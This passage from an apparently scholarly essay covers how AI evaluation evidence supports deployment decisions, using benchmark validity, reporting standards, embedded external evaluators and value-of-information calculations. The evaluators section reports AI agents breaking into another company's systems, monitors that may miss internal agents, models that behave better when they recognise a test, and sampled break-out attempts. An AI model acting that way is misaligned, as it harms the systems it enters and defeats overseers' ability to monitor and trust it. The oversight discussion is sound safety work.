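P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B), summed over the possible states d of the draft.

The average catch rate gives P(Z | D), which leaves out the benchmark score, B. Using it isn't safe here, because high scorers make the kind of mistake that reviewers miss, so the score still helps predict the final memo even when the state of the draft is known.

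Reynolds accepts that "defective draft" was too coarse an outcome, and that recording invented citations and missing precedents separately would have exposed the mismatch and is a repair. But someone has to know the distinction matters before they can record it, and they can't learn that from a checklist.

### Chains, agreement and direct evidence

Studies can support a decision without building on one another. Reynolds uses "composition" only for cases where one study's conclusion is a premise of the next, as when benchmark scores predict draft defects and draft defects predict defects after review. In "convergence", separate studies bear on the same claim, as when a benchmark and an expert assessment both suggest that a model reasons well. In "replacement", direct evidence from where the system is used makes the earlier study unnecessary for the decision.

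Two tests can agree without either one predicting behaviour, and this is easy to overlook. Reynolds cites work by Jung and colleagues (2026), who gave language models psychological tests designed for people. Scores on the sexism and racism tests correlated at 0.47, much as theory predicts, which is some evidence about what the tests measure. But the scores failed to rank the models by how they behaved on related tasks, and for sexism and racism the ranking by test score ran opposite to the ranking by behaviour. An employer who took the agreement between tests as evidence about behaviour would have been misled.

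The law firm's own study is an example of replacement. The firm wants to let lawyers use the tool for two questions in Ontario employment law: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice of dismissal is reasonable. It takes 200 recent requests of each kind, and two lawyers list the required precedents before anyone sees the tool's memos. The tool drafts each memo twice, once normally and once with irrelevant cases placed near the top of its search results. Scorers assess the memos before and after a lawyer's review, without knowing which version they have.

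The firm decides in advance to accept a use if the 95% upper bound on the share of final memos that are defective is below 3% and no untraceable citation survives review. It rejects a use if the lower bound is above 3% or an untraceable citation survives. Reynolds made up the results to show how the rule works.

| Request and search results (all figures hypothetical) | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | 95% bound | Untraceable citations left | Conclusion |
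|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, normal | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Upper, 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Upper, 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, normal | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Lower, 5.90% | 2 | Rejected |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Lower, 8.41% | 3 | Rejected |

With normal search results, 19% of the tool's drafts on termination clauses and 26% of its drafts on reasonable notice are defective, which isn't a great difference. After review, the rates are 0.5% and 9%. If the firm had studied review only on termination clauses and assumed it worked equally well on notice, it would have expected about 0.7% of the reviewed notice drafts to be defective.

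The firm tests four claims and will act on any that pass, but Reynolds notes that his rule doesn't limit the chance of at least one false pass. If the firm divided its 5% error allowance equally among the four claims, the upper bound for the first row would rise to about 3.15%, and even the supported claim would be unresolved. Finding no untraceable citations in 200 memos is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%.

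The firm cannot tell from this study whether the developer's benchmark predicts defects, because it tested only one system, whose benchmark score is the same for all 400 requests. To find out, it would have to test several different systems on the same requests. If the model or the database changed to a later version, the firm would need new evidence, but it could reuse its precedent lists and scoring rules.

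Magesh and colleagues tested legal tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. They also counted incomplete answers, which Thomson Reuters' tool gave to more than 60% of queries. Vendors' promises of "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" didn't address incomplete answers, and Magesh's team found no empirical evidence accompanying such promises. These rates don't predict how often another product, or a newer version of the same one, will fail, but they are a good reason for a law firm to count incomplete answers as well as hallucinations.

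### What an average can hide

A report can also leave out details that the next study needs. Reynolds shows this with three imaginary sets of 100 questions, with each question scored from 0 to 1 before and after a change in conditions. If δ is the change in one question's score, the average change is the mean of δ, and the item instability is the mean of |δ|, which ignores whether a score rose or fell.

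In set A, no score changes. In set B, 50 scores rise by 0.20 and 50 fall by 0.20, so the average change is 0 but the instability is 0.20. In set C, no score changes, but ten questions have an expected loss of 0.80 both before and after. A producer who publishes only the average change reports zero for all three. Publishing the instability as well distinguishes set B, but A and C still look the same because neither figure shows failures that existed before and didn't change.

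Suppose the housing agency's vendor updates its chatbot and reports that overall accuracy is still 84%. In a case like B, replies about office hours may have improved while replies about appeals got worse. In a case like C, the chatbot may have been wrong about appeals from the start. The agency needs accuracy on appeals before and after the update, and it can't work that out from the overall figure.

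Scores move this way on real benchmarks. Reynolds reports figures from Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), who added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the average score typically moved by 0.7 percentage points, while scores on single questions moved by an average of 6.8 points. Some of that movement may be variation between runs, and the 32 comparisons share questions and related models, so they provide less evidence than 32 independent results would.

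Publishing the worst-affected questions helps, but a producer who picks the worst tenth from noisy scores will exaggerate how badly they were affected, because some scored badly by chance. The producer can avoid this by using half of the runs to choose the questions and the other half to measure them.

### What a producer should report

A user can't reconstruct any of this from a bare score. The producer therefore has to supply at least six things.

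| What to report | What the housing agency needs it for |
|---|---|
| System version and test date | To check that the chatbot on sale is the one the vendor tested |
| Harness, including prompts, tools and limits | To repeat the test, since the harness alone can change a score greatly |
| Items: how many, how chosen, which belong together, and an example | To judge whether they resemble tenants' questions |
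| Scoring rule, who or what applied it, and how often people agreed with it | To estimate how many passes are mistakes |
| Uncertainty, number of runs and marks for each item | To tell a real lead over another chatbot from luck |
| Uses the result does not support | To avoid relying on it for, say, appeals that the vendor never tested |

In *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, a paper on AI-generated scholarship, Jing (2026) proposes that every evaluation come with a statement of its materials, tasks and criteria, the inferences it permits and the conditions under which it fails. A historical essay might pass every citation check and still borrow its main argument from another book. Anyone who then cites the check as proof of original research claims more than it tested. Of the items in Jing's statement, producers have the least incentive to provide the failure conditions,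 because these give buyers a reason not to buy.

*Evaluation Cards* collects published results into one searchable record and marks what is missing. It traces each score to its source, so someone checking the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH can see that the number is accuracy on one part of a particular version of that benchmark. Researchers can see which settings were not reported, and officials get a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

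The paper covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacks at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The reply length limit is missing in 95.6% of cases and the randomness setting in 93.9%. Records of agent tests never include the plan or the limits the agent worked under. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider reported a result, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied 16.6% on average.

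For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have nothing to compare it with. When several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

*Evaluation Cards* reports that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation that the paper looks for, but this is the paper's least reliable figure. Much of that documentation comes from automatically generated benchmark descriptions, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have. The median benchmark therefore has no such description, and the low figure partly reflects what the tool collected rather than what benchmark makers wrote. The count of missing settings may likewise include some that developers published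 in a format the tool doesn't read.

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is much narrower and more detailed. Its 28 criteria cover benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Besides describing a test's settings, a developer should state which results would indicate a dangerous capability or rule it out, what evidence would disprove its conclusion, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. The standard assesses only the reporting, so a poor test with a thorough write-up would still do well.

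Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, manually checked OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro against a set of criteria. The best-documented tests of each model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. Seven criteria were completely unmet in all three reports. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of how the developer got the best performance from the model, or concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions.

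All three reports came out before the standard, which the three reviewers had helped to write. The reviewers reduced the risk of bias by having two people assess most tests separately and by asking the companies to comment on their judgments. They picked companies that already reported more than most, so the average developer in 2025 probably did worse. The counts do not show how the same companies report now.

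A missing detail can change the conclusion a reader draws from a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, using a version in which the model picks one answer. When the test's makers required the model to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did state which version it had used, and the makers published their recommended method only later. But a reader who didn't know that the easier version could hide progress would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 on the test.

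*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that producers should release the questions, the test conditions, the model's replies and the marks for each reply, not just a better summary, so that users can run their own analyses. To show that this is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million replies from 444 models.

The archive reveals a fault in one of the bAbI puzzles that a total score would not show. The puzzle is meant to test deduction. For example, it states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped questions by which models got them right, the groups largely matched the correct answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and all but six of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Some models seem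 more likely to answer with certain animals, perhaps because wolves are more commonly feared, and their scores partly reflect that tendency.

Item-level data would serve the housing agency best. With the marks for each question, the agency could calculate accuracy on appeals, see where two chatbots differ and spot faulty questions. It would still need a statement of what the results mean, of the kind STREAM requires, because it can't tell from raw data what the producer intended to test. A record like Evaluation Cards is most useful earlier, when the agency is finding out whether anyone besides the vendor has tested the product.

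### Why producers withhold detail

Security is the best reason to withhold details, since a full account of how a model helped with a weapons question could help a malicious reader. McCaslin and colleagues accept this reason, and recommend that developers show the sensitive parts to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include its statement in the report. Reed and colleagues add that a developer can usually redact an example question and still convey what kind of task it is. Claude Opus 4's report, however, described a private test of 33 bioweapons questions without showing whether they required recalling facts or planning.

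But security explains few of the gaps in the audits. A developer could probably disclose the randomness setting it used on a mathematics test, or how many times it ran the test, without helping a terrorist.

Contamination is a more general concern, because a developer could train its next model on any questions and answers that an evaluator releases. The item-level paper argues that public questions are easier for developers to filter out of training data, and that published replies help outsiders detect cheating. But filtering works only if developers want to do it, and detecting contamination afterwards doesn't make the test valid again. The paper's stronger suggestions are to keep some questions back, give access only to verified users, or release the data after a fixed delay.

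In many cases a producer could publish the marks without the questions. A table with a code and topic for each question, and a pass or fail for each chatbot, would let the agency compare chatbots and calculate margins of error, but would give a developer very little to train on. The agency couldn't check the questions from this table, so it would also need a few sample questions.

The objection that reporting takes too much work is stronger for some details than for others. Releasing a model's replies doesn't require running the test again, but someone has to convert, check and upload them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* acknowledges that maintaining a shared archive takes continuing effort from many groups. Stating the number of questions takes only a minute. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template because staff often write these reports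 under pressure to release a model on time.

Users also have some responsibility. Reynolds proposes that developers supply item-level results and notice of changes, and that firms test the system on their own cases and report failures to the developer. If a developer will neither say what changed nor let a customer keep the old version, the customer has evidence only about a product it may no longer be using.

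### What outside evaluators can confirm

A complete report can still be false, so someone other than the producer has to check the results. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and no reporting checklist would have prevented that.

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models through the same kind of interface that customers use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses serious risks, because developers use their models internally long before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper says that testing the final version could not have caught problems like this, because they arose earlier in development. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it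 stands to gain if developers accept this argument. The argument is still a good one, because evaluators can't find problems in stages of development they never see.

Labs themselves disclosed several such incidents in 2026. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a short article in *Science*, Holz credits them for this but objects that nobody outside the labs could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. That goes slightly too far, because an outside company can notice a break-in to its own systems. But it can't see what instructions the agents had or how many similar attempts failed.

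In September 2026, the leaders of several large developers committed to hosting embedded evaluators, who would have much the same access to training, testing and deployment as employees. Six companies then signed a voluntary White House document. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), but no law requires the companies to keep either promise.

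With such access, an evaluator could verify much of what readers of a published report must take on trust. It could compare reported scores with the logs, find tests that the developer ran but didn't mention, and check whether the developer's monitoring covers all of its agents. It could read how staff responded to a warning. Logs of a model's ordinary work would also help the evaluator assess models that behave better when they recognize a test.

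It can be hard for outsiders to establish even which model the evaluator tested. The essay *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies give an auditor access to a model at least a week before release, but notes that it isn't easy to verify that the public gets the same model. An evaluator embedded in the company could in principle compare the two models' files.

Even with full access, an evaluator cannot know how a model will behave in circumstances nobody has tried. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of a test. Reuel told NPR that results become less certain as evaluators move from single models to systems of several agents, because more things can vary.

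The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a distinction that announcements can obscure, since access is only an opportunity to collect evidence. If an evaluator spends a month at a company and finds no problems, there may have been none, or the evaluator may have had too few people, looked in the wrong place or not been told about a project. A buyer who learns only that "independent evaluators had full access" can't tell which explanation is right. The evaluator has to state which claim it examined, what it did and what problems it could have found.

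If an evaluator reads 300 randomly chosen agent sessions and finds no break-out attempts, the 95% upper bound on the rate of attempts is about 1%. At a company that runs a million sessions a month, there could still be up to about 10,000 attempts a month.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organizing embedded evaluations around the developer's own safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. This suits claims that are specific enough to disprove. A single unmonitored agent would disprove "our monitor checks every internal agent", but an evaluator wouldn't know what to look for to test "our models are safe". Because the developer would choose the claims, evaluators should also be free to report on risks the claims don't cover.

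GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with how developers monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned (pursue the goals their developers intend). The assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months. GovAI also argues that having assessors work inside the company allows stronger security controls, which answers part of the developers' case for keeping outsiders away.

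Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees them can prepare the model for them, deliberately or not. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that such exposure makes it hard to trust the results or the evaluator's independence, and that both sides therefore need privacy protections. Keeping the questions secret could be harder when the evaluator works on the developer's computers.

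Independence also depends on money. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and that accept no payment tied to their findings. The letter also asks that evaluators keep full editorial control. These conditions allow a fixed fee, and an evaluator that depends on one developer's fee has reason to worry that the developer will not renew its contract. The essay on the evaluations ecosystem suggests spreading the funding among companies, governments and donors so that no evaluator relies on any one of them.

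The letter also asks companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. This would help outsiders, who otherwise have to trust one evaluator instead of the developer. But evaluators who all rely on the same logs from the developer can agree and all be wrong, so they should report which evidence they collected themselves. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by members of an international network of government evaluators, says that evaluators should provide enough information for others to understand their results and use them responsibly. An outside evaluator's report therefore needs the same six items as the vendor's.

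## Turning evidence into a choice

Even a report with all six items may not change what its reader does. Suppose an outside evaluator tests a chatbot for the housing agency and writes an accurate, complete report. If the agency would buy the chatbot whether it passed or failed, it has paid for a valid result that it cannot use. A result matters to its reader for its value of information, which is how much seeing the result before choosing improves the expected outcome.

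Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define it as the best a user can expect with the result, minus the best they can expect without it:

Value of information = Σ P(r) × max E[U(a, s) | r] − max E[U(a, s)]

Here r is a possible result, a is an action, s is the true state of the system and U is the value of the outcome. The sum covers every possible result, and the user picks the best action after seeing each one. The subtracted term is the value they can expect if they pick one action before seeing the result.

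### A worked example

The agency can deploy the chatbot or keep only its phone line. The chatbot is adequate if tenants would be better off with it, and inadequate if they would be worse off. The agency estimates a 30% chance that the chatbot is inadequate, based on its experience with earlier purchases. Deploying an adequate chatbot gains 10 units, where a unit might be £10,000 over the life of the contract. Deploying an inadequate one loses L units, and not deploying gives 0. The evaluator's test fails 80% of inadequate chatbots and passes 90% of adequate ones.

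Of 100 such chatbots, 70 are adequate and 30 are not. The test passes 63 of the adequate ones and 6 of the others, so a pass lowers the chance of inadequacy from 30% to 6/69, or 8.7%. It fails 7 adequate chatbots and 24 inadequate ones, so a fail raises the chance to 24/31, or 77.4%.

Suppose L is 40. Without the test, deploying has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so the agency would keep its phone line and get 0. With the test, it would deploy only after a pass, for an expected value of 0.63 × 10 − 0.06 × 40 = 3.9. The test is worth 3.9 units, or £39,000, and the agency shouldn't pay more than that for it.

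Other values of L give very different answers. If p is the chance that the chatbot is inadequate, deploying it is worth 10(1 − p) − Lp. This is positive when p is below 10 / (10 + L), or gain / (gain + L) in general. That fraction is the agency's decision threshold, the probability at which it switches from one action to the other.

| Loss (L) | Decision threshold | Without the test | After a pass (8.7%) | After a fail (77.4%) | Value of the test |
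|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.3% | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy | 0 |
| 5 | 66.7% | Deploy | Deploy | Don't deploy | 0.5 |
| 40 | 20.0% | Don't deploy | Deploy | Don't deploy | 3.9 |
| 200 | 4.8% | Don't deploy | Don't deploy | Don't deploy | 0 |

The test is equally accurate in all four rows. Its result doesn't change the better choice when L is 2, where deploying is better even after a fail, or when L is 200, where not deploying is better even after a pass. The test has some value for any L between about 2.9 and 105. Its value is highest, at 4.9 units, when L is about 23, because deploying and not deploying would look equally good to the agency without the test.

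A result is also useless to a user who can't act on it. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove this in a model of a firm that runs an AI agent and tests it regularly. If the firm can't repair the agent, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, testing only adds to its costs. If it can repair one of two faults, the value of learning which is worse equals the difference between them. If repairs were free and unlimited, the firm would fix everything and wouldn't need to know which fault was worse. These results are theoretical, although the paper estimates other parts of the model from 2,611 job interviews that an AI agent conducted. An agency that has signed a three-year contract without an exit clause is in much the same position as the firm that can't make repairs.

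### When to pay for more evidence

The zeros for L = 2 and L = 200 call for different responses. A perfect test would let the agency deploy every adequate chatbot and no others, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. When L is 2, the agency already expects 6.4 without a test, so even a perfect test would add only 0.6. When L is 200, a perfect test would add the full 7, so a better test is worth looking for. A test that caught 95% of inadequate chatbots and passed 90% of adequate ones would be worth 3.3.

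The agency could also add a second test. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first test's, a chatbot that passed both would have only a 2.1% chance of being inadequate, which is below the 4.8% threshold. The two tests together would be worth about 3.3, although either one alone is worth nothing. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen with any kind of information, and that the opposite can happen when a new signal mostly repeats what the user already knows. Independence is a strong assumption for two chatbot tests. For example, if neither includes questions about appeals, both will pass a chatbot that gets appeals wrong.

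People who overlook this can make worse decisions with a result than without it. Suppose an official reads that the chatbot passed, then reads about the same pass in the vendor's brochure and counts it as further evidence. She would put the chance that the chatbot is inadequate at 2.1% instead of 8.7%, and at L = 200 she would deploy it. Deciding this way has an expected value of 6.3 − 12 = −5.7, whereas never testing would give 0. The value of information can't be negative for someone who uses it correctly, because they can ignore it, but Amin and colleagues show that information can do harm when people double-count it.

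*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for evidence, under which a benchmark is complete for a decision only if the same action is right for all candidates with the same results. The agency's test isn't complete, since 6 of the 69 chatbots that pass should be rejected, but it is still worth 3.9 when L is 40. Most decision makers therefore don't need a complete benchmark.

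Their calculation of what missing evidence is worth is more useful, though it uses data on chemicals and materials, not language models. In one dataset, models predicted the formation energy of materials, but the decision depended on the band gap, which affects how a material conducts electricity. Acting on the energy predictions alone led to a wrong decision for 20.3% of materials. Measuring the band gap wherever the predictions left doubt meant measuring it for 97.5% of materials, so the share of wrong decisions fell to 0.128%. Each measurement is worth making if it costs less than (20.3 − 0.128) / 97.5, or 20.7%, of what a wrong decision costs. In a dataset on toxic chemicals, where only 1.19% of decisions were wrong before any extra measurements, the limit was 1.18%.

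The agency can use the same calculation to decide whether officers should check replies. If checking every reply would cut the share of wrong replies from 16% to 2%, checking is worthwhile if each check costs less than 14% of what a wrong reply costs.

### One pass mark for many users

An evaluator that publishes only "pass" or "fail" decides for all its users how to balance the risk of passing inadequate systems against the risk of failing adequate ones. Suppose it raises the pass mark, so that the test fails 95% of inadequate chatbots but passes only 60% of adequate ones. Three agencies with the same 30% prior but different losses from each kind of error would value the old and new pass marks differently.

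| Loss (L) | Value with the original mark | Value with the stricter mark |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 40 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.2 |

The agency with the most to lose needs the stricter mark, but the other two are better off with the original, so no single mark is best for all three. The evaluator can instead report whether each chatbot scored below both marks, between them or above both. Each agency can then apply the mark that suits what it stands to lose.

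Salaudeen and colleagues argue in a footnote to *Measurement to Meaning* that even if someone measures a property perfectly, a claim based on a cut-off can be invalid when the cut-off doesn't fit the consequences of misclassification.

### Blackwell's theorem

Some tests are better than others for every user. The theorem that resulted from the statistician David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) specifies exactly when this is the case.

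Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, state the theorem in terms of "garbling". Suppose test A gives result d with probability σ(d | s) when the system's true state is s. Test B is a garbling of A if its results have the probabilities

σ′(d′ | s) = Σ κ(d, d′) σ(d | s), summed over the possible results d of test A,

where κ(d, d′) is the chance of turning result d into result d′ and doesn't depend on s. In other words, someone who had A's result could produce B's by adding random noise, without learning anything more about the system. The theorem says that B is a garbling of A if and only if A is worth at least as much as B to every ideal decision maker, whatever their priors, options and losses.

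If test B is a garbling of test A, meaning that B's result is A's result with noise added, then A is at least as useful as B for every decision. Anyone with A's result could add the noise themselves and act as they would have on B's result. If B is not a garbling of A, then B is worth more than A for at least one decision, even if B looks like a much worse test.

Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) shows that when there are only two states, such as adequate and inadequate, the comparison depends only on the rates of the two kinds of error, which for the chatbot test are false alarms and misses. The original mark has 10% false alarms and 20% misses, and the stricter mark has 40% and 5%. To match the stricter mark's 5% misses, someone who knew only the original result would have to reject three quarters of the passing chatbots at random, which would raise false alarms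 to 77.5%. Someone who knew only the stricter result could match the original mark's 20% misses by passing some of the failing chatbots at random, but would still have 34% false alarms instead of 10%. Neither version is a garbling of the other, so each is better for some users.

Many choices about reporting are simpler, because one report is a garbling of another. A pass or fail is a garbling of the score behind it, and an overall score is a garbling of the topic scores. A user who handles information well is therefore never worse off with the more detailed report. For example, *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) notes that two sets of probability judgments can tie on a standard measure of how well they separate cases and still support opposite decisions at different thresholds.

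By the same reasoning, Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation of a model's prediction has no value to an ideal user who already has the prediction and the data behind it. Real users often can't extract everything from the data, so an explanation may still help them. The agency would have the same difficulty with 10,000 marked replies from a vendor, so a good summary would help it as long as it also got the replies.

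### When a modest validity coefficient is enough

Psychologists who selected job applicants faced the same question long before AI. In the 1930s they often judged a test by its "efficiency", 1 − √(1 − r²), where r is the validity coefficient. A test with a coefficient of 0.25 has an efficiency of only 3%, and one with a coefficient of 0.5 has 13%, so most employment tests looked nearly worthless.

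Taylor and Russell (1939) argued in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* that an employer wants to know how many of the people it hires will do well. That depends on the test's validity coefficient, the share of applicants who would do well if hired (the base rate) and the share the employer hires (the selection ratio). They published tables for working it out. If half of all applicants would do well and the employer hires the top tenth on a test with a coefficient of 0.25, 67% of those hired will do well. With the same test, the figure is only 52% if the employer has to hire nine applicants in ten, and no test helps if it has to hire everyone. If only 5% of applicants would do well, hiring the top tenth raises the figure to 11%, about twice the base rate, but most of those hired will still fail.

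*Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* explains that the tables give what diagnostic testing now calls the positive predictive value, or the chance of success given selection. The chatbot test has the same structure, with a base rate of 70%, a selection ratio of 69% and a predictive value of 91%.

A weak test helps most when the selection ratio is low, as when a buyer picks one chatbot out of ten. The tables assume a large pool, so the benefit with only ten chatbots would be slightly smaller than they show. If the coefficient is 0.25 and half of all chatbots are adequate, the top scorer of ten would be adequate about 65% of the time, and the top scorer of three about 58%.

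Taylor and Russell count a hire who barely succeeds the same as an outstanding one. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser addressed this in their 1957 book *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions*, which treats tests as aids to decisions and values them by their outcomes. In the usual form of their model, the gain per person hired is

r × SD × z − C,

where SD is the standard deviation of the value of people's work, z is the average test score of those hired, in standard deviations above the applicants' mean, and C is the cost of testing per hire. The gain before costs is proportional to r, so a test with a coefficient of 0.25 provides a quarter of what a perfect test would, not 3%.

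Suppose the value of a chatbot to the agency and its tenants over a contract has a standard deviation of £100,000. On average, the top scorer of ten will score 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the test has a coefficient of 0.25, the expected gain from choosing the top scorer is 0.25 × 1.54 × £100,000, or £38,500. If testing all ten costs £10,000, the expected net gain is £28,500.

That figure assumes the agency would otherwise have chosen at random. If it would have picked a chatbot after a good demonstration, and demonstrations also predict performance, the test adds less. The standard deviation may also be hard to estimate before anyone has used the chatbots. Both methods rely on a validity coefficient, so they can compare the chatbots with one another but not with the phone line.

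### Five steps for reaching a decision

Salaudeen and colleagues recommend five steps for getting from evidence to a decision. They note that the same claim and evidence can justify a "go" in one context and a "no-go" in another, just as a pass justifies different decisions for agencies with losses of 40 and 200. Their steps overlap only partly with the calculation.

| Step in *Measurement to Meaning* | Closest part of the calculation |
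|---|---|
| Set the maximum risk that each stakeholder will accept | The decision threshold |
| Define the claim's scope, rate the evidence for it and list unresolved risks | The meaning of "adequate", the prior and the test's error rates |
| Require stronger evidence where the potential harm is greater | A larger L, which lowers the threshold |
| Review the claim with developers, domain experts, risk owners and outside auditors | None |
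| Record the decision and its reasons, and publish them | None |

The steps are better suited to evidence that nobody can express as a probability and to decisions that involve several parties. For example, they call for independent replication of a medical triage system's evaluation, which is sensible even if no one can quantify the benefit.

These steps don't show how much risk is too much. One committee could set its limit at 5% and another at 30%, and neither could use the steps to check whether its limit fits its losses. A committee could also count the same harm twice by setting a low limit because the stakes are high, then raising the standard of evidence for the same reason.

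The steps also leave out what people lose when a good system isn't deployed, which a committee that discussed only risk could easily miss. If tenants wait two hours to get through by phone, an adequate chatbot might gain 40 units instead of 10. With L at 40, the decision threshold would then be 50% instead of 20%, and the agency should deploy the chatbot without testing it.

The last step allows for a middle outcome, where specific gaps remain but a mitigation plan and a re-evaluation date keep them within limits. This can be added to the example as a third action. Suppose officers check every reply about appeals. The gain from an adequate chatbot then falls to 6, and the loss from an inadequate one falls from 40 to 10. Deploying with these checks and no test has an expected value of 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2. The test would still raise the expected value to 3.9, but it now adds only 2.7 because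 the checks already prevent some of the harm the test would have prevented.

### When people disagree about the numbers

The agency often doesn't need an exact prior, which helps because it may have little basis for 30% and its officials may each have a different figure in mind. When L is 40, the best policy for any prior between 3% and 53% is to follow the test, deploying after a pass and not after a fail. An official who starts at 10% and one who starts at 45% should therefore make the same choice. When L is 200, the range is only 0.6% to 18%. After a pass, an official who starts at 15% would deploy but one who starts at 30% would not, so they need evidence about the prior, such as how many of the agency's earlier purchases turned out badly.

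The test's error rates may be a bigger problem. To estimate what share of inadequate chatbots a test catches, someone has to run it on chatbots that have already proved inadequate in use, and there may not be many. If the test caught 16 out of 20, the 95% interval for its catch rate would run from about 56% to 94%. With L at 40, the test could then be worth about 1.1 to 5.6 units, so an agency that pays 1 unit for it can still be fairly confident that it is worth the price.

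People may also disagree about how bad a failure would be without this affecting the decision. Someone who puts L at 10 and someone who puts it at 80 would both follow the test, though they would disagree about deploying without one. More generally, when nobody can specify the losses, Guo and colleagues suggest defining a class of decision problems and analysing the worst case. If one test does at least as well as another throughout the class, users can choose it without agreeing on the losses. This method can't settle the choice between the two pass marks, because which one is better depends on whose losses count, which isn't a statistical question.

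### Rare disasters and other people's losses

Expected values are least reliable for very unlikely, very severe harms. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the chatbot has a fault that would expose every tenant's file, a loss of 100,000 units. If the gain from deployment is 10 units, deployment is justified only when the probability of the fault is below about 0.01%. A test that passes 90% of sound chatbots would have to catch more than 99.1% of faulty ones before a pass could justify deployment. To demonstrate that catch rate, the test would have to catch every one of more than 300 chatbots known to have the fault.

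Some organizations deal with such harms separately. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on testing digital products, describes guardrail evaluations, in which a rare but damaging failure may block a launch even if average quality has improved. It contrasts these with evaluations that help developers find weaknesses. A weakness such as a coding agent's trouble with one kind of debugging should block release only if users encounter it often enough or its consequences are serious enough. Capability thresholds, which commit AI developers to extra safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough, are also a kind of guardrail.

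A guardrail is easier to defend than a guess about a one-in-ten-thousand chance, but someone still has to decide how rare a failure must be, because no test can show that it will never happen. Changing the options is often better. If the agency doesn't give the chatbot access to tenants' files, it no longer needs to test whether the chatbot will expose them.

The person who decides may not be the one who bears the loss. In Zhang and Esposito's model, the firm minimizes its own costs, but when its interviewing agent fails, a candidate's job application suffers. The model counts the candidate's loss only to the extent that it adds to the firm's costs.

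The agency could make the same mistake. Suppose an inadequate chatbot causes the agency 5 units of losses through complaints and extra work, and causes tenants 35 through missed payments. If the agency counts only its own losses, it would deploy the chatbot untested, and it would value a test at 0.5 units. If it also counts the tenants' losses, it would not deploy the chatbot untested, and the test is worth 3.9. So if the test costs 2 units, an agency that counts only its own losses would turn it down, even though the test is worth more than that to the agency and its tenants together.

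The natural remedy is to count tenants' losses in L, and a liability rule that made the agency compensate tenants would give it a reason to do so. But when gains and losses are added up, small benefits to many people can still outweigh a disaster for a few. If 10,000 tenants each save ten minutes and 20 are evicted after bad advice, some people will object to the chatbot whatever the total is. They could limit the harm that any one tenant may suffer, and use expected values only to choose among options within that limit.

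## How developers, regulators and buyers have used evaluations

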